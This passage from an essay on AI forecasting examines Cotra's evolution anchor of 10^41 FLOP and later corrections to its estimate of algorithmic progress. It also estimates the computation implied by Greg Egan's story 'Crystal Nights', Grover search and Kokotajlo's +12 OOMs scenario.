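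Comments that Alexander collected show how this can happen. Shulman argued that most progress in AI has followed from growth in computing power, partly because researchers find better methods once they have enough of it to experiment with. Others asked whether old methods could match new ones if given more computation. Christiano looked at chess and found that a team with modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computation the winner used, but that it is practically impossible to reach the 2015 standard by giving the old algorithms more computation. Mark Xu suggested that extra computation helps each algorithm a lot within a certain range and very little above it.

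If that is right, the evolution anchor is an upper bound only for an evolutionary algorithm that keeps improving until it has used 10^41 FLOP. Existing artificial worlds such as Tierra have stalled after a tiny fraction of that much computation.

Alexander's own verdict in 2022 was lukewarm. He regarded evolution's total computation as irrelevant except as an extreme upper bound, since the evolution of Australia's marsupials surely wasn't necessary for human intelligence. He was moderately persuaded by Shulman's view of progress and by Christiano's observation that human inventions usually differ in efficiency from their natural counterparts by a few orders of magnitude. But the report's dates were close to what he already believed, so he saw little reason to change his mind.

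### What the forecast got wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander thinks that Cotra correctly predicted that more computation would drive progress, but that her median date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible. The main mistake he identifies is her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress.

He relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared Epoch AI's newer data with Cotra's assumptions and with a 2023 model by Tom Davidson that extended her work. Cotra and Davidson expected effective computation (the amount available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it) to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Available computation alone grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while the forecasts had assumed they would improve by about 30%.

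Such differences compound, so after five years effective computation was more than 200 times higher than expected. Alexander puts the gap between the models of 2020 and AGI at about 12 orders of magnitude. Closing it would take almost 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, until around 2042, but under 12 years at 10.7-fold, until around 2032. This is only a rough check, but Crox's full recalculation of Davidson's model also moved its median from 2043 to 2030.

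Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this part of her model. She started from the image classifiers mentioned above, for which the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. She then lowered the rate because nobody can directly optimise for a transformative task that no model has yet performed. Her adjustment made the error worse, but even the unadjusted rate would have been far too low. Alexander attributes this to image classification being an easy problem on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, while the most advanced models had more room for progress.

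The diagnosis convincingly explains growth since 2020, but it doesn't show that the corrected date of 2030 is right, because nobody yet knows how much effective computation AGI requires. Alexander argues that the choice of anchors mattered little, since the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and leave an estimate near the most plausible ones, though he admits this may have been luck.

His article describes the evolution anchor itself carelessly. It gives the total as 10^45 FLOP, 10,000 times Cotra's figure. It also calls all animals except nematodes a rounding error, though Cotra estimated that humans alone now perform about 70% as much computation as nematodes do.

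The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's conclusion mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue, since even a simulation of evolution becomes affordable if computing power grows for long enough. Revisiting the objection, Alexander replies that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption matters little. That may be true of the forecast as a whole, but the evolution anchor depends heavily on continued hardware progress, because running the simulation on present chips would take far too much energy.

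By 2022 Cotra's personal median had moved to 2040, and Alexander thinks it is probably earlier now. Concerns about the evolution anchor can't explain most of this change, because even removing the anchor completely would have made the original median only a few years earlier.

### The upper bound after six years of progress

AI systems have become far more capable since Cotra wrote. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this by how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a system can complete half the time. It puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at a few minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the longest its tests can reliably measure. Yudkowsky's prediction that the GPT approach would soon stop improving has held up badly, although developers have changed the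 approach, notably by adding much more reinforcement learning.

Systems like these were first trained by gradient descent on human text and other human data. According to published estimates, their training used far less than 10^41 FLOP. Cotra's hypotheses refer to the methods of 2020, so a fair comparison has to allow for better algorithms since then. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is still 12 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

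It is also about ten times the median of the lifetime anchor, the hypothesis of Cotra's that requires the least computation. Under that hypothesis, transformative AI would more likely than not have been possible by 2025. AI has not yet caused a change comparable to the industrial revolution, which is some evidence against the hypothesis, though the effects might lag behind the technology.

Recent progress supports treating the highest anchor, 10^41 FLOP, as an upper bound on the compute needed to build AGI. Systems that can do hours of skilled work have appeared using 14 orders of magnitude less compute than that, so the remaining problems would have to require vastly more compute to reach the bound. If AGI arrives after a run of 10^30 FLOP, Cotra's upper bound will have been correct but too loose to constrain the forecast much.

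None of this tests whether 10^41 FLOP of simulated evolution would produce a human-level mind, because language models learned from people who already had one. Anyone who expects language models to stall before AGI has more reason to care about the answer. But they would also have to add the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which the anchor omits, and perhaps to repeat the simulation after many failed runs.

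## Egan's "Crystal Nights" measured against the estimates

Greg Egan's story *Crystal Nights* (2008) describes a project that evolves talking creatures in less than three years. Because it is fiction, it is no evidence that the method would work, but it gives enough detail to work out which computations the method avoids and roughly how much computation would remain.

The billionaire, Daniel Cliff, has bought a secret process for making a new kind of processor, a photonic crystal five centimetres square and five millimetres thick that computes with light instead of electric currents. He shows one to Julie Dehghani, an AI researcher he wants to hire. She runs standard benchmarks, and its rating in FLOP/s has far more digits than she expected. The rating stays the same when she runs programs whose steps must happen in sequence, so the speed comes from one processor and not from a cluster. Such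 a machine would suit simulating evolution well, because each generation depends on the one before it.

Egan never says how fast the crystal is in numbers, and he never mentions a quantum computer. Each crystal is an ordinary but extremely fast computer that costs about half a billion dollars.

### How the Phites evolve

Dehghani turns the job down, so Cliff hires Lucien Crace, who has a doctorate in genetic programming. Their virtual planet, Sapphire, contains crab-like creatures called Phites. Living things there consist of beads, small spheres with a few simple properties and no internal chemistry. Beads multiply in plants when the sun shines, and animals get theirs by eating. The beads never mutate. To reproduce, two Phites pool their spare beads and sculpt an infant, partly by copying each other's bodies.

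Phites can see and rearrange beads easily, so they also copy strangers. On a high plateau with thin air, five blue Phites capture a pink one and dissect it alive to study the organs that help it breathe. A few blues will try the design, and if it works, the whole tribe will adopt it. Cliff decides to keep both species, since competition will keep them sharp. Crace instantly erases the other ten million Phites, and the few thousand survivors spread across the planet. The crystal then runs at full speed until monitoring software reports something interesting.

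Sometimes Cliff regrets a decision and rewinds history to try another path. He can't keep every variety running, but he stores enough information to bring back lost species.

After eighteen months the Phites show a basic theory of mind: they can work out what another Phite knows. By the end of the second year they use simple tools, build shelters, grow plants and are at least as intelligent as chimpanzees. They still have no language, so Cliff and Crace arrange famines. Crace blights the main crops and introduces a plant that is edible only after complicated processing, or a clever and dangerous prey animal. Most groups starve, and mutated relatives replace them. The famines go on for months and kill hundreds of millions of tribes before the Phites begin to talk. Dehghani had refused the job because of this kind of suffering.

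The Phites talk about grief, among other things, which convinces Cliff that they are conscious. He abolishes death, and also birth to save space. Their ideas then evolve instead of their bodies, and software called the Thought Police spreads the ideas Cliff wants and holds back the others. The Phites develop writing, mathematics and science, redesign their own brains, and eventually escape into a universe they create.

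### What each device saves

| Device in the story | Cost it avoids |
|---|---|
| Beads without chemistry | Simulating cells and genes |
| Game-like physics | Simulating realistic air, water and materials |
| Copying rivals' anatomy | Waiting for useful mutations to spread by descent |
| Mass culling | Running branches that seem to lead nowhere |
| Rewinding | Starting again after a dead end |
| Famines that reward planning | Selecting for traits unrelated to intelligence |
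| Culture in place of death | Growing and testing new brains for every improvement |

Sapphire's beads and simple physics would not reduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, because she counted only neurons. Without them, though, simulating bodies and the environment would raise the total, perhaps by thousands of times for creatures with brains as small as a worm's. Even Sapphire's stars are painted on, and they exist only so that the Phites can discover astronomy.

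Egan's most original way to save computation is to let the Phites copy their rivals' traits. A useful mutation normally takes hundreds of generations to spread through a large population, if it survives at all. When one Phite has a better lung, its enemies can copy the design within a lifetime. Copying can also combine traits from separate species, which sexual reproduction cannot do. Crace points out that bacteria swap genes, but that no animal has ever dissected another species to steal its abilities. Copying probably works better for lungs than for brains, because an observer can see how the parts of a brain connect without learning what they do.

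Culling redirects computation more than it reduces it, because the survivors soon fill the planet again. If the promising branches contain 3,000 of ten million Phites, erasing the rest eventually gives those branches about 3,000 times as much of the crystal's computing time. This helps only if Cliff can recognise a promising branch, which nobody could have done among early worms. Rewinding lets him correct mistakes, but the failed attempts still use computation. If only one choice in ten works out, each advance takes ten times as much computation on average. Culling a population to a few thousand also removes most of its variety, which can slow later progress.

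The famines select for intelligence, but they are slow tests. Cliff considers making starvation quicker and more merciful, but Crace warns that this would shorten the time hunger has to push the Phites to solve problems. In Vector's *BSFA nominee*, a discussion of the story on a science fiction journal's website, one reader assumed that the programmers must have given early Phites points for finding food or shelter. Another replied that the Phites live and die by the physics of their world. The story supports the second reading, since Cliff changes the environment and never scores the Phites. His computer therefore has to simulate whole lives, whereas a scored test might take an hour.

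Cultural evolution greatly reduces the computation needed, because one brain can try many ideas. But someone has to decide which ideas to encourage, and Cliff needs a separate crystal for this, one of his eventual three. A contributor to the same discussion complained that Egan doesn't explain how the Thought Police software could identify the beginnings of writing or science. The criticism is fair, because a fitness function for ideas is probably harder to write than one for brains.

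Existing experiments use some of the same techniques on a far smaller scale. *JaxLife* (2024) leaves out low-level physics and has evolved agents with rudimentary communication, agriculture and tool use. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes a grid world with 10,000 agents, a thousandth of the Phite population that Crace erases.

### The computation the story implies

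Egan gives no total, so any figure is a reconstruction from clues in the text. The population is about ten million, the number that Crace erases. At full speed the Phites can think "millions of times faster" than people, which suggests a factor of at least 10^6. Reaching language takes between two and three years, or about 6 to 9 × 10^7 seconds. The total is therefore

**10^7 Phites × FLOP/s per brain × 10^6 × 6 to 9 × 10^7 seconds**

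The size of a Phite's brain is the missing quantity. The table uses 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron for insects and Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain.

| Brain of each Phite | FLOP/s per brain | Speed of the crystal (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 10^8 | 10^21 | 6 to 9 × 10^28 |
| Honeybee | 10^9 | 10^22 | 6 to 9 × 10^29 |
| Human | 10^15 | 10^28 | 6 to 9 × 10^35 |

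With human-sized brains, the project needs between 10^35 and 10^36 FLOP, over 100,000 times less than the evolution anchor. This estimate is probably too high for the story, because the Phites have only reached the level of chimpanzees by the end of the second year. With honeybee-sized brains, the project needs somewhat less than 10^30 FLOP, between 1,000 and 2,000 times as much as xAI used to train Grok 4, though nobody knows whether a brain that small could support language.

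The speed is the least well supported input. Elsewhere Egan writes that the Phites could make what people would consider millennia of progress in months. Taken literally, that is a speed-up of only about 10,000, which would lower every total by a factor of a hundred. It would also leave only 20,000 to 30,000 simulated years for evolution, far too few for crabs to evolve language.

Even a million-fold speed-up allows only two to three million simulated years. People took roughly 200 times as long to evolve from the worm-like ancestor we share with octopuses. If a Phite generation lasts ten years, that is 200,000 to 300,000 generations. Under the old limit of one bit per generation, selection could add at most 300,000 bits, or about 37 kilobytes. Later work allows much more information per generation, and Phites also copy useful designs directly. Even so, the story requires evolution to take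 little computation and to happen extraordinarily quickly.

A real crystal could run faster while the simulated brains were still small. A machine that simulates ten million human-sized brains at a million times normal speed has enough computing power to run the same number of honeybee brains at a trillion times normal speed. At that rate, a billion years of insect evolution would take about nine hours.

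The speed of light might prevent this. Light takes 1.7 × 10^−10 seconds to cross five centimetres, even in empty space. If the program updates the world once per simulated millisecond, and each update needs a signal to cross the crystal, the simulation can run at most about six million times faster than real time, which agrees with Egan's "millions". The limit is not strict, because signals within one small brain travel shorter distances, but distant parts of the planet would still have to stay synchronized.

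The larger machine is also hard to believe. At 10^28 FLOP/s, it would match ten trillion Nvidia H100 chips. Even a perfect room-temperature processor that erases information in the ordinary way would give off 3 to 30 gigawatts of heat at that speed, as much power as several large power stations produce, and the crystal fits in one hand. The honeybee version would match ten million H100s and give off 3 to 30 kilowatts. Cliff's crystal would therefore have to be either a reversible computer or a machine for simulating fairly small brains.

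### Dehghani's maze

Dehghani doubts that this speed would help. "We're in a maze, not a highway," she tells Cliff, and says she is held back by a lack of insight, not computers. Cliff replies that he wrote a program for solving mazes when he was twelve. She answers that such programs scale badly, and in half a day she could design a maze that would defeat his program even on the crystal.

The arithmetic supports her. A simple program can solve a maze by exploring every place in it once. A square maze with 1,000 places along each side has a million places. With ten dimensions instead of two, it has 10^30, and with twenty, 10^60. A computer that checked 10^28 places a second would explore the ten-dimensional maze in less than two minutes but would need about 3 × 10^24 years for the twenty-dimensional one, and brains can vary in far more than twenty ways.

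Cliff accepts the point and says he wants to hire her because her strategy would be much better than a blind search. Evolution does not have to be blind either, as long as partial success raises an animal's chances. Their disagreement is about whether a path of small improvements leads through the maze and whether the programmers can arrange rewards along it.

When the famines keep failing, Cliff gives up on strategy and tests one random mutation after another, trusting in "sheer time, sheer numbers." If this lasted six months of real time at a million times normal speed, a population of ten million Phites, each living ten years, would go through 5 × 10^11 lives, or about 2^39. If language needed a particular combination of 39 two-way choices that were useless separately, the crystal would have a good chance of finding it. If it needed 80, the search would take more than a trillion times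 as many lives. The Phites learn to talk because Egan put language within the crystal's reach, and nobody can assume the same of a real attempt to re-run evolution.

Later in the story, after the Phites improve their brains, they adopt a new language that Crace's software can't translate. He stops the simulation and devotes a whole crystal to the problem for an hour, without success. A larger team of linguists works on it for six months and also fails, although they have a complete record of every Phite's brain.

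### What a quantum computer would add

Readers might imagine that a quantum computer could rescue the blind search. The relevant method is an algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996. Suppose that exactly one of N candidates passes a test, and the failures give no hint about where to look. An ordinary computer needs about N/2 trials on average, while Grover's algorithm needs about

**(π/4) × √N rounds**

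For a trillion candidates, this is about 800,000 rounds instead of 500 billion trials.

The quantum computer starts with all the candidates in superposition, a state that assigns each one a number called an amplitude. The square of a candidate's amplitude is the probability that a measurement will find it. At first every amplitude is 1/√N. In each round, the program runs the test on the whole superposition, reverses the sign of the successful candidate's amplitude, and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. Each early round raises the successful candidate's amplitude by about 2/√N. After roughly √N rounds the amplitude is close to 1, and a measurement will almost certainly find the successful candidate.

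Grover's algorithm speeds up blind search, but evolution with a good fitness function is already much faster than blind search. To find one string of 100 binary digits when only the perfect string scores, Grover's algorithm needs about 10^15 rounds. If each correct digit raises the score, an ordinary program that flips one digit at a time and keeps the improvements typically needs only several hundred trials. Designing better intermediate rewards could therefore save far more computation than using a quantum computer.

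To test a Phite, the machine would also have to simulate its growth, learning and surroundings as one coherent, reversible quantum computation, and any information that leaked out would ruin the superposition. A Phite's success also depends on its neighbours, so the computation might have to include the whole tribe.

Each generation depends on the one before, so Grover's algorithm could only speed up the search within each generation. It might need a few thousand rounds to find the best of ten million mutants. It would barely help to find parents in the better half of the population, because half the mutants qualify. An engineer could instead treat an entire evolutionary history as one candidate. If one history in 10^12 produced intelligence, the search would need about a million runs instead of a trillion, but each run would have to keep its superposition intact for the whole simulated history.

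Error correction adds a large overhead. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, calculated how long a search must run before a square-root saving makes up for slower hardware. They expected one important quantum logic gate to take about 170 microseconds, roughly 500,000 times as long as a clock cycle on an ordinary processor. If a quantum test takes t_Q seconds and an ordinary test takes t_C, then M quantum tests replace M² ordinary ones. The two machines finish together when M = t_Q/t_C, after a time of

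**t_Q²/t_C**

For a test with only 100 gates, the break-even time is 2.4 hours against a single ordinary processor core and about a year against 3,000 of them. For a more realistic optimisation problem, it is 320 days against one core, and it rises to 880,000 years if the ordinary computer gets a millionfold speedup from running tests in parallel. Evolution is easy to run in parallel because different processors can test different members of a generation.

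The same formula gives absurdly long break-even times for Phites. Each gate in the test adds about 88 seconds. Simulating a Phite with a honeybee's brain for an hour takes 3.6 × 10^12 operations. Even if each operation needed only one quantum gate, the quantum computer would have to run for ten million years to catch up with one ordinary core, or ten trillion years for a human-sized brain. Both figures are too low, because a floating-point operation needs many gates. The modest quantum computers that Babbush and colleagues consider are also far too small to hold the billion or so synapses of a honeybee.

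The break-even time falls with the square of quantum gate speed. Gates a thousand times faster would reduce the honeybee figure from ten million years to ten, but comparing the quantum machine with a million ordinary processors would raise it to ten million again. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021), a study of calculations in finance, used improved circuits and reached a less pessimistic estimate, but still found that a square-root saving was unlikely to give an advantage on a modest error-corrected machine. Theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can do better than a square root for blind search. If M quantum tests could replace M⁴ ordinary ones, the 880,000 years would shrink to about five hours.

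### Kokotajlo's search with 10^35 operations

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo considers a larger budget on ordinary computers ("OOM" stands for order of magnitude). He asks what researchers could have built by 2020 if every computer had become a trillion times faster in 2016. The largest projects of the time used about 10^23 FLOP, so they would have had 10^35. He describes five projects and names one "Crystal Nights" after Egan's story. It is meant for people who think neural networks lack some essential ingredient that only a search like evolution would find.

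Cotra's figure for evolution is 10^41 FLOP, so the search has to be a million times more efficient. Kokotajlo suggests several ways to achieve this:

- Start with large-brained land animals that reproduce sexually, which he thinks might save one or two orders of magnitude.
- Give the creatures "magic traits", such as coming back to life a few times, passing parts of a trained brain to their offspring, or growing large brains at no cost in food.
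- Stop wasteful contests such as the evolution of ever larger antlers, raise the mutation rate, and intervene when a species gets stuck.
- Reward intelligence directly, for example with monoliths that dispense food to any creature that solves a puzzle.

He gives a number only for the first of these, so at least four of the six orders of magnitude have no estimate behind them. To support the last, he points out that people bred dogs much faster than wolves evolved in the wild. But dog breeders mostly worked with variation that wolves already had, while this search has to produce abilities that no creature in the simulation has yet.

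The budget is not absurdly small. A honeybee's brain, at 10^9 FLOP/s, takes 100,000 times as much computation as Cotra's worm. Even so, 10^35 FLOP would run ten billion creatures with honeybee brains for about 320 million years, or a million creatures with human-sized brains for about three million years. This approach needs less computation mainly because it simulates far fewer animals. If used to simulate worms, the budget would cover only 500 square kilometres of the Earth. Nobody knows whether populations of this size would be enough for intelligence to evolve.

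The environment is a more serious problem. Kokotajlo proposes a planet-sized world with more realistic physics than any video game. One computer running Minecraft for every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface would use up the 10^35 FLOP in about 1,300 simulated years, leaving nothing for brains. The world would therefore have to be much smaller or cruder.

A commenter with aerospace experience raised a related problem, that engineers' simulations often match the real world poorly because good experimental data is lacking. Kokotajlo replied that the physics does not have to be accurate, only complex in the right ways, and that Egan's characters deliberately chose physics that was easy to compute and likely to produce intelligence. This is a good answer to the demand for realism, but nobody has shown which simplified worlds are complex in the right ways.

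Kokotajlo thought there was a 90% chance that 10^35 FLOP would have been enough for transformative AI with the ideas of 2020, while Cotra's distribution implied about 50%. Kokotajlo's figure covers all five projects, including much larger versions of the neural networks that already existed, so it does not measure his confidence in evolution alone. He said he could hardly imagine all five failing unless intelligence needs some special structure that even this search would be too small to find, as in Dehghani's maze.

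The AI researcher Rohin Shah made a similar objection using the nematode *C. elegans*. Simulating its 302 neurons for a day with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, and repeating this for 100 generations of 100 worms, would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or roughly three dollars' worth of computing. Yet as far as he knew, nobody had produced a convincing simulated worm. He was criticising another of the five projects, which searches for working variations on a scanned human brain, but he had similar doubts about the rest. Such plans leave many details unspecified, and searching through all the possibilities can quickly exhaust the available computing power.

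Kokotajlo answered that worms may be unusually hard to copy, because their genes can specify each of 302 neurons individually, and that he wanted any working brain rather than a faithful copy. Both points weaken the comparison. Still, the worm example shows that something other than a shortage of computation can stop a project, and Shah's objection applies especially to a scheme whose designers must invent a whole world.

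In a footnote, Kokotajlo also gives Shulman and Bostrom's range as 10^38 to 10^51 FLOP. He calculated it from the speeds they printed, so his range repeats their arithmetic error. Their inputs give a minimum of 3 × 10^41 FLOP, so by their method too, the search would have to reduce the computation by at least six and a half orders of magnitude, instead of about three.

Another of his five projects would train a language model on the world's text, audio and video, and then evolve large organisations of copies of the model that divide tasks among themselves. He calculated that 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP would be enough for 50,000 generations of 50,000 organisations. On present chips, either project would use about as much energy as the world uses in 170 years.

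### Unlimited computation in *Permutation City*

Egan had earlier imagined evolution with unlimited computation in his novel *Permutation City* (1994). The novel's Autoverse is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, with its own simplified chemistry. A programmer designs a bacterium for it and a planet on which the bacterium's descendants might evolve, but no computer on Earth could simulate the planet long enough to find out whether they would. The characters then launch a simulated computer that can keep adding processors to itself without limit.

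The planet runs on that machine for billions of years with all its chemistry intact, and intelligent swarms of insect-like creatures evolve. Nobody has to erase ten million animals to make room for a promising few, or replace cells with beads. Repeating evolution would be as feasible at 10^60 FLOP as at 10^41, and if one planet had bad luck, the programmer could run another. She still has to invent the chemistry and the first organism, and if she chose badly, intelligence might never evolve, however long the planet ran.
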